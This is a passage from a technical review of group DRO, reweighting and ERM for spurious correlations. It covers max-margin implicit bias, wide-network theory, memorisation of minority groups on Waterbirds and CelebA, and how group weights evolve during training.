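| Steps | Parameters with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Parameters with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, −0.25, 0.25) | (0.40, −0.05, 0.45) |
| 10 | (0, −0.94, 0.94) | (0.22, −0.52, 0.74) |
| 100 | (0, −1.00, 1.00) | (0.00, −1.00, 1.00) |

After one step, the equally weighted model predicts 0.25 and −0.25, which both have the right sign. The other model predicts 0.85 and 0.35. It is already close to the target on the example with the high weight, but its prediction on the other example has the wrong sign until the sixth step. Classifying by sign would therefore give different results under the two weightings at first, but the same results later.

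When training starts from zero, the parameters always have the form $c_1x_1+c_2x_2$. Fitting both targets requires $2c_1+c_2=1$ and $c_1+2c_2=-1$, and neither equation contains the group weights. The solution is $c_1=1$ and $c_2=-1$, so training ends at $(0,-1,1)$.

Many other parameter vectors fit both examples, including $(1,-2,0)$. Gradient descent would reach that solution if it started from $(1,-1,-1)$, again for any positive weights. The solution it reaches therefore depends on the training inputs, their targets and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues suggest improving it with more training data or a better pretrained starting point.

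The weights must stay positive because a zero weight removes an example. With weights of 1 and 0, the model fits only the first example and ends at $(0.5,0,0.5)$, where it predicts the wrong sign for the second. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis that restates the theory, also notes that deleting examples can change the solution in a way that reweighting them cannot.

Zhai and colleagues also tested the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with the two digits as the groups. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters separately with ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO. All three methods reached zero loss at the same parameters, and the group DRO weights settled at positive values.

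### Logistic loss: the same direction for all weights

For two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the usual classification loss is the logistic loss:

$$\ell=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big),\qquad m=y\,(\theta\cdot x).$$

The quantity $m$ is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. Dividing $m$ by the length of $\theta$ gives the example's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to the other.

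The logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up all the parameters, so they grow without limit. This scaling doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the classifier depends only on the parameters' direction.

When $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A weight $q$ then acts like a shift in $m$:

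$$q\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log q)}$$

On Waterbirds, fixed reweighting gives each waterbird on land a 62-fold weight, which is equivalent to lowering its $m$ by $\log 62$, or about 4.1. This shift matters greatly when the values of $m$ are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 500.

As the parameters grow, the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the updates, because $e^{-m}$ shrinks fastest for the others. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where this leads for unweighted linear classifiers. The direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose smallest distance to any training example is as large as possible. More precisely,

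$$\theta(t)=\hat\theta\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat\theta$ points in the max-margin direction and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term eventually outgrows the second.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to changing weights in two steps. They first show that if the weights do not approach zero, the loss approaches zero, and the direction converges, then the limit must be the max-margin classifier, even if the weights keep changing. They then prove that the loss and the direction do converge as assumed if the weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small enough. The result relies on the exponential tail of the loss and can fail for losses with a slower tail.

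In the two-point example, the max-margin direction is again $(0,-1,1)$. With equal weights, gradient descent follows this direction from the first step. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second and third parameters grow in magnitude without limit, while the first settles at $\tfrac13\log 9\approx0.73$. The unequal weights therefore have a permanent effect on the parameters, but that effect shrinks relative to the length of the parameter vector. At a learning rate of 0.5, the vector is 54 degrees from the max-margin direction after one step, about 7 degrees after a thousand and about 3 degrees after a million.

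The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to the max-margin direction usually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as increasing the size of the parameters while slowly rotating their direction.

Zhai and colleagues ran into this limit when they repeated the six-image test with the logistic loss. After 10 million epochs, the unit-length parameter vectors from ERM and from the reweighting methods were still about 0.06 apart (roughly 3 degrees). Training had stalled because the loss had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

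### Very wide networks

Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but very wide ones are nearly so during training. With many units in each layer, each parameter has to move only a little to fit the data. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the start:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f^{(0)}(x)+\big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ measures how the initial network's output for $x$ changes with each parameter. In this approximation, it replaces the input $x$, and the proof for linear models applies again. Each update is a combination of the gradients at the training examples, and only one such combination fits all the targets.

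The hard part is proving that the approximation holds throughout training while the weights change. Zhai and colleagues do this for fully connected networks with squared loss. They assume that the weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small and the gradients at the training examples are linearly independent. Under these assumptions, after unlimited training, the reweighted network and an ERM network started from the same initial parameters give nearly the same output for any new input of length at most 1. The bound on the difference is proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the layers, so halving the bound requires layers 16 times as wide. If the outputs agree on every input, the two networks also have the same accuracy in every group.

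This theorem does not carry over to the logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation around their starting values breaks down. Zhai and colleagues point this out and turn to penalised training, in which the parameters stay finite. Their results for unpenalised training therefore cover wide networks with squared loss and linear models with logistic loss, but not the usual combination of a neural network with logistic loss.

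### Weights can still change the speed

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, had already given an account of fixed weights. They too find that a linear classifier approaches the max-margin direction for any positive, bounded weights, and they estimate how fast. For weights that sum to 1, the distance to that direction after $t$ steps is at most a constant times

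$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\log t}.$$

Here $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the smallest distance from a training example to the max-margin boundary. The list $p^*$ gives each example's contribution to the max-margin classifier, and only the examples closest to the boundary contribute. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\|w)$ is zero when the weights equal these contributions and grows as they diverge. In the two-point example, each input contributes half, so the term is 0 for equal weights and 0.51 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is consistent with the slower approach under unequal weights.

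Training therefore converges fastest when examples near the boundary have high weights. If the rare examples are near the boundary, raising their weights would bring the model to the common end point sooner rather than keep it away.

For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't need very wide layers. They penalise the size of the parameters and show that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best solution's smallest margin, adjusted for parameter size, approaches the largest possible value for any bounded weights on the training examples. The result requires a network without bias terms, and gradient descent may not find the best solution. Two networks with the same smallest margin can also classify new images differently.

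Xu and colleagues also trained the weights together with a classifier, and the weights flattened to a constant. This is limited evidence about group DRO, because their weights and classifier were both trained to lower the loss, whereas group DRO changes its weights to raise it.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

All these results concern models that fit, or at least correctly classify, the whole training set. If a model cannot do this, the weights keep their influence. Xu and colleagues prove that the weights permanently shift the boundary when no linear classifier can separate the classes. Vo observed the same on the crescents, where after 10,000 epochs the boundary of a linear classifier still depended on the weights, but that of a small network did not. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights for last-layer retraining when the model has too few parameters to fit all its data.

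Sagawa and colleagues' long group DRO runs came close to meeting this condition. The remaining assumptions are harder to justify.

**Linear or very wide networks.** A network that stays near its linear approximation hardly changes its internal features during training. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that results for such networks may not transfer to ordinary ones. ResNet-50 and BERT are not fully connected networks like those in the theorem, and ResNet-50 also contains batch normalisation, which preserved some of the effect of the loss weights in Byrd and Lipton's residual network.

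The proof assumes plain gradient descent. *Contextures* extends the result to Adam as long as the training loss reaches zero, but Soudry and colleagues state that Adam changes the implicit bias, the particular solution that training tends towards. The two-point example supports Soudry and colleagues. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Adam's first step is a multiple of $(1,-1,1)$, because Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. This step is not a combination of the two inputs, so the proof no longer determines where training ends. Byrd and Lipton still saw the effect of weights fade under Adam, but the theorem cannot explain why.

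In a linear classifier with logistic loss, the values of $m$ for the examples closest to the boundary grow roughly like $\log t$. After 100,000 steps, $\log t$ is only 11.5, so a shift of 4.1 from a 62-fold weight is still considerable. The limit of unlimited training is therefore a poor guide to how much the weights still matter when a real run ends. Zhai and colleagues concede that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but argue that even with early stopping, reweighting methods rarely beat ERM in real applications.

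One condition is that the group weights settle at positive values, which fixed weights do by definition. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this for group DRO only on the six images of digits, and it may not hold for larger networks and datasets.

### What the common end point leaves unexplained

If the assumptions hold, group DRO and ERM end with the same worst-group accuracy. That does not explain why group DRO's worst-group accuracy peaks and then falls. The weights could stop mattering even if both methods ended with high accuracy on every group, and then worst-group accuracy would not need to fall.

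Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain part of the early advantage of re-weighting. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With classes weighted inversely to their size, the network had progressed evenly on all four digits by step 70, and test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier.

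They reproduce this pattern in a two-layer linear network with squared loss. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, ordinary training takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or about 3.2 times as long for $R=10$. With weights inverse to the square root of class size, it takes at most about 1.4 times as long, however large $R$ is. Weighted and unweighted training end with the same fit. The analysis covers only the training data, so it explains why weighting helps the network learn rare classes sooner, but not why test accuracy would later fall.

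The theory also fails to account for Waterbirds, where group DRO stayed well ahead of ERM in Sagawa and colleagues' long runs even though both models had fitted the worst group's training images. The tie on CelebA fits the prediction better, although equal worst-group accuracy does not show that the two models are the same. On Waterbirds, the runs may have been too short, the network may have been too far from its linear approximation, or the group weights may not have settled. The published accuracies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

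## Why does the fitted model fail on the smallest groups?

When ERM and group DRO end at the same solution, that solution often fails on the smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues explain why in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation. A large network can fit the Waterbirds training set in more than one way. It can learn the backgrounds and memorise the few birds on the wrong background, or it can learn the birds and memorise the ones that are hard to recognise. Training tends towards whichever solution needs less memorisation. If that is the first, the network fits all 56 waterbirds on land by memorising details of those photographs, which don't help it classify new photographs of waterbirds on land.

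### Small models did better than large ones

If memorisation is the problem, a model too small to memorise should do better on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with fixed reweighting by group. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random projections of the features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. All figures in the table are percentages.

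| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6 | 74.4 |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit everything | 100 | Below 40 |
| Waterbirds | 90 projections | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Waterbirds | Enough projections to fit everything | 100 | 57.6 at best |

Average test accuracy improved with model size on both datasets. But the large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fitted every training example from those groups.

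The small models evidently found patterns that work for all groups. A large model could have learned the same patterns and memorised the examples that did not fit them, so it cannot have done worse for lack of capacity. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

These experiments compare different models at the end of training rather than following one model over time, and they use fixed weights instead of group DRO.

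### Counting the examples to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues then moved to artificial data, where they could control how much memorisation each solution needs. They used 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example had 100 core values, centred on its label (1 or −1) with variance 100, and 100 spurious values, centred on its attribute with variance 1.

Averaging the 100 core values leaves a standard deviation of 1, so even the best model that uses only core features gets about 16% of examples wrong and would have to memorise roughly 480 of them to fit the training set. The spurious values predict the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relies on them has to memorise only the 300 minority examples.

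The results were consistent with this count. The best small model reached 71.5% worst-group accuracy, while large models levelled off at about 45%. With majority and minority groups of equal size, relying on the spurious features would have meant memorising 1,500 examples, and large models beat every small one. Larger models also stopped doing worse when the spurious features were centred on zero, which removed the information in them.

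They also varied the noise in the spurious features while keeping the core features fixed. Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features, measured by the ratio of the two variances. A large majority alone was therefore not enough to cause the failure.

### Why less memorisation means a smaller norm

Counting examples is only a heuristic, because gradient descent does not count them. To make the argument precise, Sagawa and colleagues use a linear classifier whose inputs have one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

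$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\big)$$

Here $y$ is the label and $a$ the attribute, each either 1 or −1. They agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups.

When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The classifier's weights on the noise features have the form

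$$w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i\alpha_i\,x_{\text{noise},i}.$$

A large $\alpha_i$ changes the prediction for example $i$ and has almost no effect on any other training or test example. Sagawa and colleagues say that the model memorises example $i$ if $|\alpha_i|$ exceeds a fixed threshold.

With logistic loss, training approaches the max-margin classifier whatever the group weights. After rescaling, that is the classifier with the smallest norm among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

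$$\min_w\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Each memorised example adds to the norm, because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and their contributions cannot cancel. This leads to two bounds, which hold with high probability when $N$ is large enough. Some classifier that ignores the core feature satisfies

$$\|w\|^2\le C_1+\frac{C_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

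and every classifier that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

$$\|w\|^2\ge\frac{C_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The $C$s are positive constants and $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. The first bound grows only with $n_{\min}$, while the second grows with the size of the whole training set. Neither bound contains the group weights.

Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the noise vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the spurious feature has no noise, and the core feature has variance 1. A weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives every majority example the required margin of 1. It gives each minority example a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its noise vector, which adds $2^2=4$ to the squared norm. The total squared norm is $1+50\times4=201$.

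A classifier that uses the core feature instead of the spurious one has the smallest norm when its weight on that feature is about 0.68. Around 680 of the 1,000 examples then fall short of the margin, most of them by a little, and making up the shortfalls brings the squared norm to about 463, which is more than the spurious solution's. But if 200 of the 1,000 examples were from the minority, the spurious solution's squared norm would be at least 640, and the core solution's would be smaller.

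The classifier that training reaches may also combine the two features. Theorem 1 covers all such combinations. If

$$\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n}\ge1-\tfrac1{2001},\quad \sigma^2_{\text{core}}\ge1,\quad \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}\le\frac{1}{16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})},\quad \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\le\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2},\quad n_{\min}\ge100,$$

then for every sufficiently large $N$ the max-margin classifier has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, with high probability. With no noise features at all, a majority share of exactly $1-\tfrac1{2001}$, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}=1$, $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}=0$ and unlimited data, the reweighted classifier exceeds three quarters.

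The theorem's conditions are extreme. They require 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and so at least 200,000 examples in all, whereas the Waterbirds ratio is about 19 to 1. The theorem proves that the failure can happen for this reason, but the evidence that it happens at more ordinary ratios comes from the simulations, which used a ratio of 9 to 1.

### How accuracy can peak before it falls

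The max-margin argument describes the model at the end of training. Worst-group accuracy can rise and then fall before that point, as it did under fixed reweighting in the linear experiment by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. They multiplied the spurious feature by 4, the core feature by 1 and the noise features by 20. The spurious attribute had a correlation of 0.8 with the label. A classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one example in a hundred billion, so the model did not need to memorise examples.

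Plots of the ERM model show small isolated regions around individual minority examples, where the model uses the noise features to override the spurious feature. The reweighted model, at its best iteration, divides the classes by the core feature. The authors do not trace how it degrades after that iteration.

A simpler case can be solved exactly. Take 950 majority and 50 minority examples, a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature equal to the attribute. Give each example a noise vector perpendicular to all the others, with squared length 400. Train a linear model from zero in very small steps, using squared loss and fixed reweighting, so that the majority and the minority each have half the total weight. Let $r_{\text{maj}}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the remaining errors on the two kinds of example. The weights on the core and spurious features then change at the rates

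$$\frac{dw_{\text{core}}}{dt}=\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{maj}}+r_{\min}),\qquad \frac{dw_{\text{spu}}}{dt}=\tfrac12\,(r_{\text{maj}}-r_{\min}).$$

At the start both errors equal 1, so the model learns the core feature and the spurious weight stays still. This is the benefit of reweighting. But each minority example has 19 times the weight of a majority example, so the model also fits its noise vector sooner. The errors shrink as

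$$r_{\text{maj}}=e^{-1.21t},\qquad r_{\min}=e^{-5t}.$$

Once the errors on minority examples are close to zero, they no longer offset the majority examples' push towards the spurious feature, and the spurious weight grows. The next table gives the spurious weight as a fraction of the core weight, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | Fixed reweighting | ERM |
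| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In this idealised data the model still classifies every new minority example correctly, because the fraction stays below 1. If the core feature varied between examples, a larger fraction would leave less room for that variation, and the model would misclassify more of the minority.

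Both methods end at the same point, as the theory of reweighting implies, but they approach it from opposite sides. In the long CelebA runs in the 2019 group DRO paper, ERM's worst-group accuracy likewise rises and group DRO's falls to the same value. The calculation covers fixed weights and squared loss, so it offers only a possible mechanism for group DRO.

### Thousands of views of the same images

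LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse under class balancing to overfitting, which they think comes from over-exposure to the rare examples. Balancing the groups repeats these examples even more often. Each blond man in CelebA then appears about 29 times per epoch, and each waterbird on land 21 times. The next table extends these counts over the long runs in the 2019 paper, with all figures rounded.

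| Dataset | Epochs | Views of each image in the smallest group | Views of each image in the largest group | Views of each image under ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 300 | 6,400 | 100 | 300 |
| CelebA | 50 | 1,470 | 28 | 50 |

Over-exposure plausibly explains why memorisation happens sooner under balancing, as it did with the 19-fold weights in the calculation above, but it does not fully explain the failure. ERM and group DRO did equally poorly on CelebA in the end, although each blond man appeared only about a thirtieth as often under ERM, so heavy repetition is not necessary for a poor result. Class balancing also repeats blond women exactly as often as blond men, about 3.4 times per epoch, so repetition alone does not explain why the damage falls on the men. Memorisation does, because a model that uses gender has to treat blond men as exceptions.

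LaBonte and colleagues also tried discarding part of the larger class before upsampling the smaller one, so that examples from the smaller class are repeated less. This lessened the collapse on CelebA. But the memorisation account also predicts an improvement, because discarding removes majority examples, so we can't use this result to decide between the two explanations.

Group DRO can weight small groups unequally even when they are the same size. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained it on SpuCoSun, a dataset of scenes with added objects that has four classes and 16 groups. Each class has three minority groups of equal size, but by the end of training group DRO had given them very different weights. They think this probably leads to overfitting on one of the minority groups, but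 they did not test it.

### A wider spread of features in small groups

LaBonte and colleagues found another difference between groups that persists after class balancing. They computed each group's covariance matrix from the vectors that a fine-tuned network passes to its final layer. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the group's variance in the direction where its features are most spread out.

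Within each class, this variance was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group, except in one class in one of the three CelebA runs. The class with the largest ratio between the two variances usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, and it did in every run on CelebA and CivilComments.

A group whose features are widely scattered is harder to keep on one side of a decision boundary, so the spread might contribute to the errors. But the group with the largest eigenvalue was not always the one with the lowest accuracy, and no experiment in the paper altered the spread to see whether accuracy changed. Estimates of the largest eigenvalue also tend to be too high when there are few examples and many features, which matters for a group of 56 images. Poor learning on the minority may equally have caused the spread.

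### When larger models help

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger networks trained with ERM are not always worse for rare groups, contrary to what the small-model experiments might suggest. They varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of BERT, trained each model until it had fitted or nearly fitted the data, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs.

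Larger pretrained models had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Size made no clear difference on two CelebA tasks or in models trained from random starting parameters.

Pham and colleagues' result conflicts less with Sagawa and colleagues' than it seems to. Sagawa and colleagues also found that increasing model size did no harm under ERM, where even small models had poor worst-group accuracy. They found harm under reweighting, when they compared models too small to fit the training set with models large enough to fit it. Pham and colleagues mostly compared models that could all fit it.

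Pretraining may also change which solution needs less memorisation. A larger pretrained network probably starts with better features for recognising birds, which corresponds to a smaller $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ in the linear model. A model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. That would explain why greater size helped pretrained networks but not those trained from scratch, though neither paper measured the noise in the features directly.

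LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet comparison with class balancing, and the benefit of size became much stronger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but left the trend unchanged, although a newer family of networks did improve with size there. Among models that did not fit their training data, scaling raised accuracy by up to 40 points. On CivilComments, accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to interpolate, while on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept improving well beyond that point. Interpolation therefore does not reliably mark the size at which scaling starts to reduce accuracy in pretrained models. LaBonte and colleagues have no full explanation for the difference between datasets.

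### Experiments that interfere with memorisation

The studies discussed so far infer memorisation from high training accuracy and low test accuracy. Several recent studies measure it directly or try to prevent it, but they all start from ERM rather than group DRO.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compared training with and without the noise features that let a model memorise individual examples. The artificial data were much like those in the linear model above, with a spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and had five times the scale of the core feature. With noise features, the model used the spurious feature, memorised the exceptions and failed on new minority examples. Without them, it again learned the spurious feature first, but could then reduce its loss only by using the core feature, and it generalised well to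 every group.

In a complementary simulation, Sagawa and colleagues removed the spurious information and kept the noise. Removing either one prevented the failure, so in these settings the failure requires both a shortcut and a way to memorise the exceptions. Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this result for linear classifiers with a vanishing ℓ2 penalty and unlimited data. The proof requires a majority share only above 50.1%, but the spurious feature must have a large scale relative to the noise.

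Real images have no separate noise features to delete, so on Waterbirds Bayat and colleagues estimated each example's self-influence, which is how much the model's probability for the correct label would drop if that example were left out of training. Minority examples had higher scores under ERM. They then trained with a modified loss that gives more emphasis to examples a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. The scores became lower and more even, and worst-group accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM. The new loss also shifts emphasis towards the minority, so the gain may not come from reduced memorisation.

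Measures of memorisation also need care because some methods approximate them by adding up an example's loss over training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that such scores largely track the spurious attribute. In a simplified model of very wide networks, they prove that if the spurious feature is strong enough, every minority example has a higher expected loss than every majority example early in training, however clear its core feature is. A high score can therefore mean that an example contradicts the shortcut, not that the model has memorised it. Fazla and Hashemi use separate scores for core and spurious features to choose training data, and do not test whether memorisation causes the failure on small groups.

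*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorisation inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers set to zero the one, two or three channels (groups of units that detect one pattern across the image) with the largest loss gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, equivalent to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Minority test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as it should if the channels held details of particular training images.

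However, this network had fitted only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, so it was far from the interpolating models that the theory describes. You et al. then fine-tuned networks to produce similar features with and without the critical channels. With ResNet-50, worst-group test accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. The fine-tuning also added a new loss and more training, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the channels.

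*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) comes closest to a direct test on real images. Nanfack and Belilovsky trained ResNet-50 on CelebA and took 100 training images of blond men. For each image, they removed channels one at a time until the network misclassified it, choosing channels that mattered little for other images. Images of blond men needed fewer removals than images from other groups. In about three quarters of cases, removing the channels for one training image raised worst-group accuracy on the test set. They measured this effect only for channels tied to blond men, so there is no comparison with channels tied to other groups.

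They then built a network with units set aside for memorisation. It uses a fifth of the units in one layer for all images and assigns each training image a fixed, random selection of the rest. Details peculiar to an image can collect in its assigned units, which the network switches off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy stayed near 45% with those units left on, about the same as for ordinary ERM, and settled near 80% with them off.

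The two figures come from the same trained network, so differences in data, loss or training time cannot explain the gap. This is the strongest evidence here that memorisation causes the failure rather than just accompanying it. It still depends on the assumption that the image-specific units hold mostly memorised details, which Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge needs further study. They also ran a wider benchmark without group labels, where the gain over ERM on CelebA was smaller, from 69.1% to 75.6%. The "group DRO" in that benchmark minimised the loss of the worst class instead of the worst group, so the benchmark does not show how their method compares with standard group DRO.

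## Do the changing weights of group DRO help or hurt late in training?

The changing weights of group DRO help most while the model still has to trade off one group's loss against another's. Once all the training losses are close to zero, the weights barely move, so group DRO behaves much like reweighting with fixed weights. If one group's loss cannot approach zero, for example because its labels are noisy, the weights keep shifting towards that group and away from the others.

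### When fixed weights can reproduce group DRO

For convex losses, the right fixed weights can do as well as changing ones. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed mixture $q^*$ of the groups has the group DRO solution $\theta^*$ among its minimisers. They assume that the loss is continuous and convex, and that the allowed parameters and mixtures form convex, closed and bounded sets. Write $h(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss. Under these conditions, it does not matter which player in the game moves first:

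$$\min_\theta\max_q h(\theta,q)=\max_q\min_\theta h(\theta,q)=V$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the best choice on the left and $q^*$ the best choice in the middle. Then

$$V=\max_q h(\theta^*,q)\ \ge\ h(\theta^*,q^*)\ \ge\ \min_\theta h(\theta,q^*)=V,$$

so all the terms are equal, and $\theta^*$ minimises the loss under the fixed weights $q^*$.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, group A has loss $\theta^2$ and group B has loss $(1-\theta)^2+0.5$. The larger of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=0.75$, where both are about 0.56. Minimizing the weighted average loss with fixed weights of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B gives the same $\theta$, but equal weights give $\theta=0.5$, with losses of 0.25 and 0.75. The right weights depend on the shapes of the losses, not the sizes of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding these weights requires solving a problem equivalent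 to group DRO, so using fixed weights doesn't make the problem easier.

For non-convex losses, suitable fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two data points and one parameter. At one parameter value, $\theta^*$, the larger of the two losses is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss with any fixed weights leads to one of two other values, where the larger loss is 1.0. This can happen if, for example, both losses are 0.6 at $\theta^*$, while the losses on the two points are 0 and 1.0 at one of the other values and 1.0 and 0 at the other. The weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is then always 0.6, while the better of the other two values has a weighted loss of at most 0.5.

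The counterexample depends on a conflict between the two points. If a network can bring every loss to zero, doing so minimises both the group DRO objective and every weighted average of the losses. So before the network fits its training data, changing weights can lead to a better solution than any fixed weights, but this argument doesn't show any advantage afterwards.

### Group DRO against tuned fixed weights

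Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, group DRO and fixed upweighting, which drew examples from every group equally often, under the same range of ℓ2 penalties. For each run, they kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard error from sampling in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
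| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, group DRO leads upweighting by only one and a half to two standard errors. It also had an extra setting to tune there, a correction for group size. Without that correction, its best Waterbirds result elsewhere in the paper was 86.0%, below the figure for upweighting, though it still reached 88.3% on CelebA.

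*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) gave both upweighting and group DRO a setting that depends on group size. Upweighting then did better on Waterbirds (86.9% to 85.0%), and group DRO did better on CelebA (86.1% to 84.3%). These results suggest that changing weights make little difference on the image datasets when both methods are tuned similarly.

The clearest evidence for changing weights comes from MultiNLI. Without the size correction, group DRO beat upweighting there by 12.9 points, and upweighting did no better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues think that upweighting emphasized the rare group too much, which hurt the others. Group DRO can correct such an imbalance, because a group's share of the weight shrinks when its loss is lower than the other groups' losses. Piratla and colleagues report the same figures for upweighting on MultiNLI, including the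 error, so they may have taken them from the earlier paper rather than repeated the experiment.

### What the weights accumulate

Each update multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of $\eta_q$ times its loss and then rescales all the weights alike, so the rescaling cancels from the ratio of any two. Let $L_g^{(t)}$ be the loss for group $g$ in update $t$, counted as zero if the update does not include that group. For groups $a$ and $b$, taking logarithms and adding up $T$ updates gives

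$$\log\frac{q_a^{(T)}}{q_b^{(T)}}=\log\frac{q_a^{(0)}}{q_b^{(0)}}+\eta_q\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(L_a^{(t)}-L_b^{(t)}\big).$$

The log ratio of two groups' weights is its starting value plus the step size times the cumulative difference in their losses. All the weights settle at positive values exactly when this sum approaches a finite limit for every pair of groups. The weights may not settle this way even if the losses approach zero, because the losses may shrink too slowly. The next table shows the weight ratio for three invented loss patterns, with equal starting weights and $\eta_q=0.1$.

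| Difference in loss | Ratio after 1,000 updates | Ratio after 100,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per update | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| $1/t$ at update $t$ | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Stays at 0.01 | 2.7 | About $3\times10^{43}$ |

With squared loss, the errors of a linear model that can fit its data usually shrink exponentially, as in the first row, so the weights settle, though not at equal values. With logistic loss, the losses fall roughly as $1/t$, so the ratio can keep drifting, as in the second row. Raising a group's weight also makes its loss fall faster, which can bring two groups into balance. But if all of a group's examples lie far from the decision boundary, its loss falls faster than the others' anyway, and its weight can drift towards zero.

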